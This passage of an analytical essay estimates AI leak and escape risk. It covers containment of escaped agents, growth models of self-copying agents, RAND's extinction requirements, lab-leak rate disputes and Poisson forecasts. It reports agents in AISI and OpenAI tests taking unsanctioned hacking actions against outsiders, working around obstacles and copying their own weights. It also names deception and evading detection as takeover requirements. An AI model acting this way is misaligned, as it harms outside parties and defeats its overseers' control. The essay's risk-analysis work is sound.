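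There is no system to shut down until someone runs the stolen weights. If the thief rents computers from a cloud company, the company can close the account. If a foreign intelligence service runs the model in its own data centre, the developer's government has few options short of sabotage or war. The thief could also set an agent loose deliberately. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) mentions this route to loss of control separately from systems that escape by themselves.

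Leaked know-how does harm only after someone uses it to build a system. That may take months and a large supply of chips, electricity and skilled staff, so governments have more time to find the project and stop it. The extra time doesn't help if they never notice the leak or can't influence the state that runs the project.

### Recalling or disabling copies

A leak of know-how can't be reversed, because people can't unlearn what they have learned. Developers can reverse a leak of weights only if they know everyone who has a copy and can get all of them to delete it. This is realistic if one colleague downloaded a mistaken upload, but not if the files are on a public message board.

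For running agents, Gruetzemacher separates containment from what he calls threat neutralisation. Containment stops a system from operating freely, but it may still exist, perhaps as inactive copies that start again later. If people restore the networks too early, they will have to contain the system again. They could leave the networks disconnected or replace all the equipment, but he doubts anyone would do so unless the damage had come close to an existential catastrophe.

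#### An illustrative model of copying

Delay makes this stage much harder because each copy can produce more copies. Suppose that one agent escapes and the number of running copies doubles every three days. After *t* days there are

N(t) = 2^(t/3)

copies, which is 4 after six days, 1,024 after 30 days and 1,048,576 after 60. The three-day figure is invented, and the result is very sensitive to it. If doubling took ten days, there would be only 64 copies after 60 days.

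Deleting most of the copies doesn't help for long. If defenders removed 99.9% of the million copies on day 60, about a thousand would remain, and a month later there would be about a million again. The number doubles every three days, which is about 26% growth a day, so defenders would have to delete about a fifth of the copies every day to keep the total steady.

The doubling has to stop when the agent runs out of computing power. Only some of the machines that can run a large model are badly enough protected, or easy enough to rent, for an escaped agent to use. A standard way to include such a limit is the logistic curve, in which growth slows as free machines run out. If the agent can obtain and keep *K* machines, each running one copy, then

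N(t) = K / (1 + (K − 1) × 2^(−t/3)).

The table compares unlimited growth with a limit of 10,000 machines, which is also an invented figure.

| Days since escape | Copies without a limit | Copies with 10,000 machines |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 30 | 1,024 | 929 |
| 40 | About 10,300 | About 5,100 |
| 60 | About 1,050,000 | About 9,900 |

The limit hardly matters in the first month, so it doesn't make a slow response safe. After two months, there would be a million copies without the limit and fewer than ten thousand with it. Defenders can also lower the limit. Cloud companies can check who is renting their machines, computer owners can fix security flaws, and governments can control the sale of new chips. These measures work even against copies that nobody has found, because they take away the machines the copies need to run on.

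Computing power limits how many copies of a model can run, but not how long a copy can be stored. Storage takes only disk space, so people can keep stolen weights for years at almost no cost, and they can simply remember know-how. Defenders might therefore end an outbreak of running agents and still be unable to rule out another.

### Repairing the damage

Repairs after a large attack would follow the same pattern as at Hugging Face, but they could fail if the attack also broke the equipment needed to make them. Engineers restoring a power grid, for example, need working communications and deliveries of fuel and spare parts.

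Some of the damage would come from the response to a leak. Gruetzemacher expects that shutting down digital infrastructure for days could cause severe shocks to supply chains, and he regards the loss of electricity as the most dangerous effect. The longer it takes to remove the last copies, the more harm the shutdown does. Officials might have to choose between ending it before every copy is gone and letting people die from the shutdown.

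Repair is simplest after the escape of a single agent, because the attack is over once the agent is gone. A thief with copied weights can attack again during repairs, and so can anyone who has built a system from leaked know-how. In both cases, engineers have to make the damaged systems more secure than they were, because merely restoring them would leave them open to the same attack. If weights were stolen, the developer can help by using its own copy of the model to look for the same weaknesses as the thief.

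### Rebuilding society

After a collapse, survivors would need food, medicine and a way to restart industry. Gruetzemacher notes that researchers have studied how to feed humanity after a global catastrophe, but that no state has acted on their findings. He also argues that a recovery would be inadequate if it restored infrastructure but concentrated power or left people unable to change course later. A government that took emergency powers to fight an escaped agent and never gave them up could turn a recoverable disaster into a permanent dystopia.

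A society that rebuilt its computers would also recreate the conditions in which the leaked technology could do harm. An inactive agent might start running again, somebody might find a disk containing the weights, and the know-how could survive in books and memories. People would at least know about the danger and could rebuild their networks with it in mind.

### RAND's study of extinction

Humanity could not recover from extinction. In May 2025, RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which examined whether an AI system could kill every human if it tried. Vermeer, who led the study, described it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He, an engineer and a mathematician hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed. They tried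 to disprove this by examining three possible routes to extinction.

**Nuclear war.** The team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, some people would probably survive the explosions, fallout and cooling of the climate.

**Engineered diseases.** A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. A combination of diseases might come closer to killing everyone, but an AI system would also have to reach the communities that isolated themselves. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* reports that the team could not determine whether this was a likely route to extinction, but could not rule it out.

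**Deliberate heating of the climate.** Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of them could make the Earth uninhabitable, whereas people could survive faster ordinary climate change by moving towards the poles. The team called this a true extinction threat that might disprove its hypothesis, though it was unclear how AI would be instrumental in causing it.

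The team concluded that an AI system would need four things to succeed:

1. the objective of causing human extinction;
2. control over key physical systems, such as chemical factories;
3. the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping it, and to avoid detection;
4. the ability to keep working without people to maintain it.

The fourth requirement is a serious obstacle for today's systems. Power stations and data centres need people to run them, so an AI system that killed most of humanity would probably lose the computers it runs on before it could reach the last survivors. Vermeer nevertheless considers it plausible that someone could build a system that meets all four requirements, perhaps unintentionally.

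He also writes that none of the extinction scenarios could happen by accident. An accidental leak could still lead to extinction if the killing that followed were deliberate, for example if a terrorist used stolen weights or an escaped agent pursued extinction as a goal. But the finding does make extinction much less likely when the only failure is a misconfigured test.

Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* objects that an AI system would not need to hurry once people had permanently lost control. It could force some people to make weapons and use them against the rest, and it would have billions of years to finish. This is a good objection to any conclusion that relies on isolated survivors holding out for a limited time. But it assumes that the system already has permanent control, which is itself an unrecoverable catastrophe, even before anyone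 else dies. The disagreement therefore affects how to divide the probability between unrecoverable catastrophe and extinction more than it affects their combined probability.

The RAND study gives no probability and examines only three known dangers. It acknowledges that someone could combine the dangers, in which case each would have to achieve less.

### What current systems can do

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, considers whether AI systems could escape human control in a way that would be extremely costly or impossible to reverse. To do this, a system would need sufficient capabilities, a tendency to use them against human control, and an environment that gave it enough access. According to the report, systems at the time lacked the capabilities. They failed on longer tasks, lost track of their progress and often could not adapt to unexpected obstacles.

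Researchers had seen models copy themselves only in certain laboratory settings. In at least one study, researchers told a model that certain files were its own code and weights, and the model then copied them to new servers. Outside such settings, models could not reliably complete key steps, such as passing the identity checks needed to rent computers from a cloud company. The report concludes that current systems "do not pose immediate loss of control risks", but that there is too little evidence to predict how the risk will change as capabilities improve.

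Part of this assessment was out of date five months later, when OpenAI's agents worked together on an attack that lasted for days and found ways around several obstacles. The agents still depended on a model that OpenAI could switch off, so the attack is much better evidence that they can sustain a hacking campaign than that they can keep running without the developer's computers.

AISI built RepliBench, a set of tests for the abilities an agent would need to survive independently. The agent would have to obtain its own weights, install them on new computers, get money or computing power to run more copies, and keep its access while people try to remove it. Failure at any of these would end the doubling in the copying model, so success at one is only weak evidence that an agent could do all four.

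Later evidence on self-replication mostly concerns single steps in that chain. Futurism reported on an experiment in which AI models looked for weaknesses in other servers so they could copy themselves there. O'Reilly, an outside expert, noted that the researchers had planted the weaknesses. He added that malicious software has copied itself for decades, but as far as he knew nobody had yet done this with language models outside a laboratory.

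*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in August, cites several newer studies of replication and resistance to shutdown. It treats them as evidence about component abilities and still finds current systems incapable of causing a full loss of control. But it cites the February report for that finding, so it is not independent confirmation. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) was published in October but covers only models released up to mid-2025. Neither paper is strong evidence about what the most capable models of late 2026 could do after an escape.

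### Would there be a second try?

Some researchers expect smaller AI disasters, often called "warning shots", to come first and push people into preventing larger ones. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* explains that people hope for a warning shot because the harm AI has done so far is tiny compared with what a much more capable system might do, so many people are waiting for more evidence.

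Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think this hope is dangerous. Their main claim is about superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work. They argue that humanity has essentially lost once it has an uncontrolled superintelligence as an opponent, because the AI would not make a clumsy mistake that gave people time to shut it down.

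*Will there be warning shots?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, accepts that smaller disasters might happen first. But it says that such a disaster would almost certainly come from a much weaker system, and that people might learn the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for example, companies might argue that they needed to build more powerful AI to defend against the next attack.

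They also doubt that AI developers could learn much from a failure. They argue that developers can only retrain a model until its bad behaviour becomes rare, without knowing what went wrong inside it. By contrast, after a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers understood the spacecraft well enough to find the probable causes and fix them.

Yudkowsky and Soares's case depends on how fast AI improves as well as how capable it becomes. Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, a critical review of their book, links the book's argument to "FOOM", in which an AI system improves itself so rapidly that it soon far surpasses humans. If this happened, few systems would spend long in the range where they could cause a major disaster but people could still defeat them. Yudkowsky and Soares write that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet.

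The opposing view assumes that AI systems will spend years in that range. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, suggests that damaging AI incidents may keep happening and argues that countries should prepare to absorb them. On this view, even a very intelligent system needs chips, electricity and people's cooperation, and needing them slows it down enough for defenders to respond.

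Some researchers think that preparation could preserve a second chance even against superintelligence. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult, but we should try* describes an optimistic RAND paper on protecting American infrastructure from a superintelligence. Gruetzemacher builds on that research by proposing physical off switches for power stations that no software can override, and robots that stop working unless people regularly renew their authorisation. A superintelligence could not get around such limits by cleverness alone, though it might persuade the people in charge of them. Gruetzemacher concedes that identifying every weakness would take enormous resources and that it is unclear which organisation could do it.

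Evidence on whether disasters prompt protective action is mixed. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that COVID-19 did not lead the world to ban gain-of-function research, even though a laboratory accident may have caused the pandemic. That was true when they wrote in August 2025, but the United States adopted stricter rules in July 2026. The change supports the idea that disasters can prompt such action, but it came more than six years after the pandemic began and in only one country.

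AI companies responded faster to the summer's incidents, but OpenAI's first repair in July lasted only a day. This is close to what Yudkowsky and Soares fear, since the company closed one escape route without dealing with the behaviour that led agents to look for another.

Warnings of this kind help only if people can act on them before a much more capable system escapes. If responses take six years and capabilities advance greatly in one year, a recoverable early disaster might do little to prevent an unrecoverable one. The argument that there is no second try applies only to systems that could defeat a determined human response, and the agents that escaped in 2026 could not.

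## Estimating how often leaks happen

Whether people see many small leaks before a serious one depends partly on how often leaks happen. To put a number on this, an analyst usually starts with a rate, which is the number of events divided by the exposure:

rate = events / exposure.

Exposure measures how much opportunity an event had to happen. For car crashes, it might be kilometres driven. For AI leaks, it could be years of laboratory work, the number of models a company has built, or the number of tests it has run.

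The forecast can depend on which unit of exposure is used. Suppose a company runs 10,000 tests on five models in a year and has one leak. Its leak rate can be correctly stated as one per laboratory-year, 0.2 per model, or 0.01% per test. If the company runs 100,000 tests on five new models the next year, the rate per model predicts one leak and the rate per test predicts ten. The best unit is the one that the number of leaks rises with, but a single year of data can't show which one that is.

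### What the biological record counts

Biologists have argued over this kind of calculation for more than a decade, and they have better data. American laboratories report accidents with "select agents", a list of dangerous microbes and toxins, to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). An average of 292 laboratories a year worked with them from 2004 to 2010, for a total of 2,044 laboratory-years.

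According to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*, these laboratories filed 639 reports of releases in that time, 11 of which described an infected worker. None of the 11 workers died or infected anyone else. Four of the infections happened in laboratories at biosafety level 3 (BSL-3), the second-highest of four levels, and none of the 11 involved a virus.

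| Event | Number, 2004–2010 | Per laboratory-year |
|---|---|---|
| Report of a release | 639 | 31% |
| Infected worker | 11 | 0.5% |
| Infected worker in a BSL-3 laboratory | 4 | 0.2% |
| Worker infected with a virus | 0 | 0 |
| Infection that spread to someone else | 0 | 0 |

An analyst could use the same records to say that a laboratory has a release about once every three years, that it has an infection about once every 186 years, or that infections never spread, depending on which event they count. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Supplementary material for "Human error in high-biocontainment labs"* (2019) gives another official total, 749 incidents at select-agent laboratories from 2009 to 2015, but laboratory incidents are a much broader category than escapes into the community.

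How exposure is measured matters just as much. About 10,000 people a year had permission to work with select agents, so the four BSL-3 infections come to 0.006% per person per year. The laboratories of the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), an American government agency, recorded hours of work instead. They had three infections in 634,500 hours between 1982 and 2003, or about 1% per full-time worker per year. The second rate is more than 150 times the first, partly because many people with permission to enter a laboratory spend little time there. The laboratories and years also differ.

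### Lipsitch and Inglesby's calculation

Some virologists modify bird flu viruses until they spread through the air between ferrets, to learn how such a virus might start to spread between people. In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014) supported a pause in American funding for this work and gave an illustrative estimate of its danger.

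They started with the four infections in 2,044 laboratory-years, or 0.2%. Then they multiplied this by the chance that an infected worker would start a global outbreak. One simulation had put that chance at 10–20%, and simpler models gave anything from 5% to 60%, so they used the wider range:

0.2% × 5% = 0.01% per laboratory-year

0.2% × 60% = 0.12% per laboratory-year, which they rounded to 0.1%.

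To estimate the deaths, they assumed that a pandemic would infect 24–38% of the world's seven billion people, the same share as in past influenza pandemics, and kill 1–60% of those infected. The 60% figure is close to the death rate among people known to have caught H5N1 bird flu. These inputs give between 17 million and 1.6 billion deaths. The 2014 article gave the range as 2 million to 1.4 billion, which *Erratum for Lipsitch and Inglesby* (2015) corrected to 20 million to 1.6 billion.

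Multiplying the deaths by the chance of a pandemic gives an expected toll of 2,000 to 1.6 million deaths per laboratory-year. This is an average over many imagined years, in nearly all of which nobody dies, while in a very few the toll is enormous. Using the NIAID figure of 1% per worker instead gives a pandemic risk of 0.05% to 0.6% per full-time worker per year.

A small yearly risk per laboratory adds up across many laboratories and years. According to *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections*, 14 laboratories were studying bird flu viruses modified to spread between mammals through the air as of 2017. If Lipsitch and Inglesby's range applied to each, their combined chance of causing a pandemic would be 0.14–1.4% a year, or about 1.4–13% over ten years.

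Lipsitch and Inglesby gave reasons why their figures might be too high or too low. The risk could be lower because most of this work takes place in laboratories with extra precautions, and because a virus that spreads between ferrets may not spread between people. It could be higher because the 2,044 laboratory-years include work at levels 2 and 4, while the four infections come only from level 3, and because some countries with weaker safety standards might take up the work.

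### Fouchier's 33 billion years

Ron Fouchier, a virologist who runs such experiments at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam, started from the same CDC data and reached a completely different answer. Fouchier, in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, argued that historical averages ignore the precautions in a particular laboratory. He counted only infections with viruses, of which there were none, and took the risk to be below one in 70,000 per person per year. Then he reduced it step by step:

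- by a factor of 10 for sealed cabinets, protective equipment, training and working in pairs;
- by 65% because his staff had been vaccinated against the virus;
- by 80% because anyone exposed would take an antiviral drug.

With ten people in the laboratory, this comes to less than one infection in a million years. He also divided the chance that an infection would spread by 100 because vaccinated and treated workers would shed less virus, by another 100 because they would go into quarantine, and by 2 because the virus was adapted to ferrets.

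| Step | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier |
|---|---|---|
| Infection, per laboratory-year | 0.2% | Below 0.0001% |
| Spread, once a worker is infected | 5% to 60% | 0.00025% to 0.003% |
| Both, per laboratory-year | 0.01% to 0.1% | Below 0.000000003% |

Fouchier concluded that his laboratory would start an outbreak less than once in 33 billion years. *Gain-of-Function Research* quotes Daniel Rozell, who noted that this is more than twice the age of the universe.

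Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, objected first to how Fouchier used a record of zero events. Seeing no events in *T* years does not show that the rate is below 1/*T*. If the true rate is *r* per year, the chance of seeing none is e^(−*rT*), which falls to 5% when *rT* is about 3. The record can therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 3/*T*. For 2,044 laboratory-years, that limit is 0.15%, not much lower than the 0.2% Fouchier wanted to replace. Viral infections had also occurred in high-containment laboratories in other countries, including Singapore, Taiwan and Britain.

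They called the factor of 10 arbitrary, and Fouchier (2015) later agreed that it was an assumption that needed more analysis. They also thought he had counted some protections twice. Many workers in the CDC data were already vaccinated or treated promptly, so the 0.2% already includes the benefit of those measures. For reduced shedding, they estimated a factor of 5 to 8 from clinical data instead of 100, and only if somebody noticed the infection in time.

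Their most important objection is that an accident can bypass several precautions at once. In three recent incidents at the CDC, staff took dangerous material out of a high-containment laboratory because they wrongly believed it was harmless or uncontaminated. Fouchier's sealed cabinets and vaccinated staff would not protect someone in another building who received such a sample. Together, his six reductions make an outbreak almost three million times less likely. But if one infection in a thousand bypasses all of them, the true reduction is at most a thousandfold.

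An analyst can multiply the failure rates of an AI company's sandbox, network controls and monitoring to estimate the chance that all three fail together. The estimate is valid only if they fail independently, but one flaw in a shared service can defeat more than one of them.

Both sides had a stake in the dispute, since Fouchier was defending his own research and Lipsitch and Inglesby were campaigning against it. Fouchier had once called the modified virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", which is hard to reconcile with his later claim that it would probably spread poorly among people. He made a stronger point when he noted that natural influenza pandemics occur about every 30 years, a rate of roughly 3% a year. Even at the top of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range, the 14 laboratories together would be less likely than nature to cause the next pandemic, though not by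 the "orders of magnitude" he claimed.

Gryphon Scientific later made a much more detailed assessment. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* reports Gryphon's estimate as a 0.002–0.1% chance a year that an accident in this research would cause a global pandemic. The estimate covers all such research in the United States, whereas Lipsitch and Inglesby's similar-looking range covers a single laboratory. The article doubles Gryphon's estimate to include deliberate misuse and multiplies it by four to cover the rest of the world, which gives 0.016–0.8%. Half of that final figure comes from deliberate misuse, so it is not an accident rate.

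### Why 10 in 122 is not a leak rate

The hacking tests run by the UK's AISI are the closest thing AI has to this kind of record, because its *Incident Report* (2026) gives both the events and the exposure. Of the 122 runs, 10 involved unsanctioned action, or about 8%. Assuming that every run was independent and had the same chance of going wrong, the 95% confidence interval, meaning the range of underlying rates that fit this result reasonably well, is roughly 4% to 14%.

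The runs were not like that, because the models differed a great deal.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The 8% therefore depends on how many runs each model got. If AISI had tested only Mythos 5, the rate would have been 21%, with an interval of roughly 11% to 35%. The other five models never showed the behaviour, but this is limited evidence of safety because they averaged fewer than nine runs each. By the rule of three (3 divided by their 44 runs), their combined rate could still be as high as about 7%.

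The runs also influenced each other. One agent left accounts and instructions in public, and later agents found and used them. There were therefore fewer than 122 independent trials, so the interval understates the true uncertainty.

The 8% estimates the chance that an agent acts against outsiders when it has a very hard hacking task, internet access and no developer filters against hacking. Even a precise estimate of that chance would not be a leak rate. AISI deliberately provided the access and switched off the filters, and no agent broke out of its sandbox, so the tests skipped the step in which an agent finds a way out. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not succeed without going beyond the task.

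To turn this into a number of leaks per year, an analyst needs two more quantities:

leaks per year = runs per year × P(route out) × P(unsanctioned action | route out).

Suppose, with invented figures, that AI companies carry out a million comparable runs a year and that one in 10,000 accidentally gives the agent a way onto the internet. Using AISI's 8% for the last factor gives eight incidents a year. If only one run in a million had such a fault, there would be one incident about every 12 years. Nobody has published the number of runs or the rate of such faults. Some of the incidents would also involve agents too weak to meet the danger threshold in the definition of a leak.

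A larger denominator would not solve the problem by itself. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026), AISI has scanned about 40,000 transcripts of past evaluations. If the scan found no other cases, the rate would be 10 in 40,000, or 0.025%, more than 300 times lower than 8%. But AISI uses tighter network controls in its other evaluations, so much of the difference could come from the controls rather than the agents, and a combined rate would not be accurate for either kind of test.

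### Fitting a Poisson rate to 2026

An analyst can avoid counting runs altogether by using time as the exposure. The usual model for this is the Poisson distribution, which describes events that happen independently of one another at a constant average rate. If the rate is λ per year, the chance of exactly *k* events in *t* years is

P(*k*) = (λ*t*)^*k* × e^(−λ*t*) / *k*!

and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−λ*t*).

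The known incidents of January to October 2026 include 13 separate events, which came from five independent containment failures. Two of those failures produced clear leaks. Five failures in ten months is a rate of 6 a year.

| Event | Number in ten months | Rate per year | 95% interval | Chance of at least one in the next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any listed event | 13 | 15.6 | 8.3 to 26.7 | Over 99.9% |
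| Independent containment failure | 5 | 6 | 1.9 to 14 | 99.8% |
| Failure that produced a clear leak | 2 | 2.4 | 0.3 to 8.7 | 91% |
| Major leak | 0 | 0 | 0 to 3.6 | No useful estimate |

Counting incidents gives very little information about major leaks, the events that matter most. The last row, which uses the rule for zero counts from the ferret dispute, is almost worthless as a forecast. Ten months without a major leak would be compatible with a rate of more than three a year. Ten years without one would rule out only rates above 0.3 a year, or about a one-in-four chance of at least one each year.

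An agent getting past a barrier has more in common with a release report in biology than with an infected worker. Suppose ten organisations (another invented number) ran risky tests throughout the ten months. Five failures in 8.3 laboratory-years would be a rate of 60% per laboratory-year, about twice the 31% rate for release reports and about 300 times the rate of infections in BSL-3 laboratories.

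#### Shared contractors

The Poisson model assumes that one event does not make another more likely. If a single fault at Irregular produced five of the 13 events, treating those five as independent makes the data look more informative than they are. This is why the first row of the table has the narrowest interval relative to its rate.

A better model draws the number of containment failures from a Poisson distribution and then draws a random number of events for each failure. It would predict quiet periods followed by clusters of events, since one fault at a popular contractor can affect several companies in the same week. Fixing that fault would also protect all of them. But five failures are too few to estimate how large the clusters tend to be.

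#### Growing use

A constant rate per year makes sense only if exposure stays constant. Suppose the risk per run never changes but companies double their number of runs every year. If there are six failures in the first year, we should expect 12 in the second and 24 in the third, for a total of 42, compared with 18 under a constant yearly rate.

Measuring exposure in runs would fix this, but companies rarely publish how many they do. Runs also differ too much to add together easily. AISI's experiment had 122 runs, while OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents for the test that led to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's record would look far safer if each agent counted as one unit of exposure than if the whole test did.

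#### Changing models

A rate based on last summer's models may not apply to newer ones. When Anthropic replayed the most serious of AISI's runs in a simulation, Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of attempts, while three newer models did so in 0–13% (Radar Digital, *Mythos 5 acted without authorization in 9 of 43 AISI tests*, 2026).

Every replay put the model in a situation that had already led to an attack, so these figures are not incident rates. They also come from the company that made the models, and the improvement might not carry over to other situations. Still, a drop of that size within months would make the July figures a poor guide to later models. Inserting remarks about possible harm to real people into Mythos 5's earlier reasoning also lowered its rate from 83% to 13%, so the details of a test can matter as much as which model is tested.

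Other evidence suggests that the problem was wider than one model. AISI ran its own simulations of the incident, and *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The paper reports similar results in models from other companies, though the tendency was strongest in Mythos 5. A more capable model might misbehave less often but succeed more often when it does, so leaks could become more frequent even as attempts become rarer.

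#### New disclosure habits

The public count also rises when companies look harder for failures or announce more of them. After OpenAI's disclosure in July, Anthropic found breaches in its older tests, and AISI later began auditing its own. A month with many announcements may therefore reflect a search through old records.

If 12 failures happen every year but the share that become public rises from 10% to 50%, the public count rises from about one to six, although the danger has not changed. The count could also fall without any drop in danger if companies grew afraid of lawsuits and stopped publishing. The choice of starting date adds another bias. An analyst who starts counting in April, when the first known tests went wrong, gets 8.6 failures a year instead of 6, because the period was chosen to begin with a failure.

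These problems bias the estimate in different directions, so no simple correction would fix it. The five failures do support a modest forecast that, if AI companies keep testing agents much as they did in 2026, another containment failure will very likely become public within a year. They give little support for a forecast of six more in that time.

### Freitas-Groff's reference classes

When a record is this short, forecasters often use a reference class, a set of past events similar enough to supply a starting rate. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff collected several for AI, but he estimated the chance that superhuman AGI causes human extinction by 2070 and the share of humanity's resources that it would come to control, not the chance of a leak.

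His main argument for the method is that, in research on forecasting, people who start from the frequency of similar past events and then adjust tend to forecast more accurately than people who reason only from the details of the case. The table shows some of his classes, with figures for a 50-year period.

| Reference class | What he measured | Range | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a much more intelligent species | Share of other species that died out | 0 to 67% | 6.7% |
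| Earlier threatening inventions | Chance that one causes human extinction | 0.6% to 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | Near 0 to 58.5% | 2.3% |
| Current AI systems | Chance of killing eight billion people | 0 to 0.1% | 0.07% |
| Known threats, such as asteroids | Chance of human extinction | 0 to 0.056% | 0.005% |

Different ways of combining the classes gave probabilities of extinction from 0.01% to about 17%, with averages from about 0.03% to 4%. Estimates of the share of resources under AGI's control ranged from 5% to 60%, with averages of about 16–26%.

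The figure for inventions shows how much such numbers owe to assumptions. No invention has ever caused human extinction, so a simple frequency would be zero. Freitas-Groff instead used a standard statistical starting point that acts as if half an extinction and half a non-extinction had already occurred. After *n* harmless inventions, the estimate is

0.5 / (*n* + 1).

Seven threatening inventions give about 6%, and 81 give about 0.6%. Whoever decides which inventions count as threatening therefore largely decides the answer.

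The result also depends on how the estimates are averaged. Freitas-Groff gave less weight to classes he judged less convincing and replaced estimates of exactly 0 or 1 with the next most extreme value. He then calculated both an ordinary average and a geometric mean, which multiplies the estimates together and takes a root. Very small estimates lower the geometric mean much more than the ordinary average. For the arrival of a more intelligent species, the ordinary average is 6.7% and the geometric mean is 0.5%.

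At least one of his published summaries must contain a mistake. For current AI systems, he gives a geometric mean of 0.139% but a highest single estimate of 0.104%, and an average can't be higher than every number in it. He described the work as rough and asked readers not to treat it as the final word.

Critics of reference classes complain of "reference-class tennis", in which each side of an argument answers the other's favourite comparison with its own. Freitas-Groff replied that some classes are still more plausible than others, and that it helps to see which ones a person must rely on to reach a high or low number. His collection is most useful for this second purpose. Someone who puts the risk of extinction near 1 in 6 has to rely on comparisons such as the effect of humans on other species, while someone near 1 in 10,000 is treating AGI more like an asteroid. Either figure might help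 check an estimate of extinction risk from all AI causes, but neither can be used as P(leak), because none of the classes covers escapes from a laboratory.

### Steinhardt's historical catastrophes

In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt used a broader class, every event known to have killed a large share of humanity. He combined lists of wars, famines, epidemics, forced labour and natural disasters. He found 11 events since 1500 that had each killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade, a rate of about 2% a year.

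The chance of a catastrophe was roughly inversely proportional to the share of people it killed. Events that kill 10% of humanity should therefore be about a tenth as likely as those that kill 1%, with a chance of about 0.2% a year, or about 5% over 25 years.

Steinhardt thought the historical record was probably incomplete because recorded catastrophes become more common in the 1500s and again in the 1900s. This is true even of famines, which better farming should have made rarer. The rate has also varied. Using a lower threshold of 0.1% of humanity, he counted nine major famines in the first half of the twentieth century and one in the second. A single average since 1500 therefore has some of the same weaknesses as the Poisson rate for 2026.

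All 11 events were wars, famines or epidemics, and Steinhardt found no technology that had directly caused a catastrophe on this scale. This is a good reason not to assume that every new technology is likely to cause one, but it is weaker evidence about AI. He found that the causes of past catastrophes tended to be large natural events, organisms that copied themselves, or groups of people who coordinated to gain land or power. AI systems can copy themselves and can be trained to coordinate, so he did not find the record of earlier technologies very reassuring.

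His count cannot be used to estimate a leak rate, because it includes no AI leaks and its threshold is far above that for a major leak. COVID-19 killed well under 1% of humanity, so it would not be among the 11 even if it started in a laboratory. The count is more useful as a check on extreme forecasts. Someone who expects AI leaks to kill at least 1% of humanity once every five years is predicting ten times the historical rate from all causes combined, and needs evidence specific to AI to justify that forecast.

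## Estimating the outcome once a leak has happened

The rate of leaks is only half of a forecast. The other half is the chance that a leak, once it has happened, ends in a recoverable disaster, an unrecoverable catastrophe or extinction. The rule that links a leak to extinction works for every tier:

P(tier through a leak) = P(leak) × P(tier | leak).

This works as written if at most one leak is likely before the forecast's end date. If there could be several, the analyst needs the chance per leak, *q*, and the number of leaks, *n*. The chance that at least one of them reaches the tier is then

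1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

Suppose that one clear leak in 1,000 (an invented figure) ends in an unrecoverable catastrophe. If clear leaks continued at the 2026 rate of 2.4 a year, there would be 24 in ten years, and the chance that at least one ended in such a catastrophe would be 1 − 0.999^24, or about 2.4%.

Analysts can base their estimate of the leak rate on a few past leaks. But no known AI leak has caused a disaster, so they have to estimate indirectly how likely a leak is to cause one.

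### What a clean record proves

It is tempting to treat the lack of disasters in 2026 as evidence that leaks are fairly harmless. It is some evidence, but very little. If each incident has a chance *q* of causing a disaster, the chance that *n* independent incidents all pass without one is (1 − *q*)^*n*. The highest *q* that the record allows at 95% confidence is the one that makes this equal to 5%:

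*q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

| Incidents without a disaster | Highest chance of disaster per incident |
|---|---|
| 2 (failures in 2026 that produced clear leaks) | 78% |
| 5 (independent containment failures in 2026) | 45% |
| 7 | 35% |
| 13 (all the events of 2026, as if they were independent) | 21% |
| 299 | 1% |

The record of 2026 has only five independent leaks, none of which led to a disaster, so the upper limit on the chance of disaster per leak is 45%. (The rule of three would give 60%, but it is an approximation for longer records.) Even seven such leaks would only lower the limit to about 35%, and it would take about 300 to bring it down to 1%.

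These are limits, and an analyst who wants an estimate from zero events has to add an assumption. Freitas-Groff starts as if half an event had already occurred, which would turn five harmless failures into a chance of 0.5/6, or about 8%. Few people would believe that one in 12 failures like those of 2026 kills more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. They would doubt it because of what they know about the agents and the systems those agents reached, and the count of failures adds almost nothing to that knowledge.

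For extinction, a clean record is even weaker evidence that the risk is low, because anyone alive to check it will find no past extinctions, however high the risk was. The 2026 incidents also involved systems that could not have kept running against a determined human response, so we can learn little from them about leaks of more capable systems.

### The 2023 contest essay

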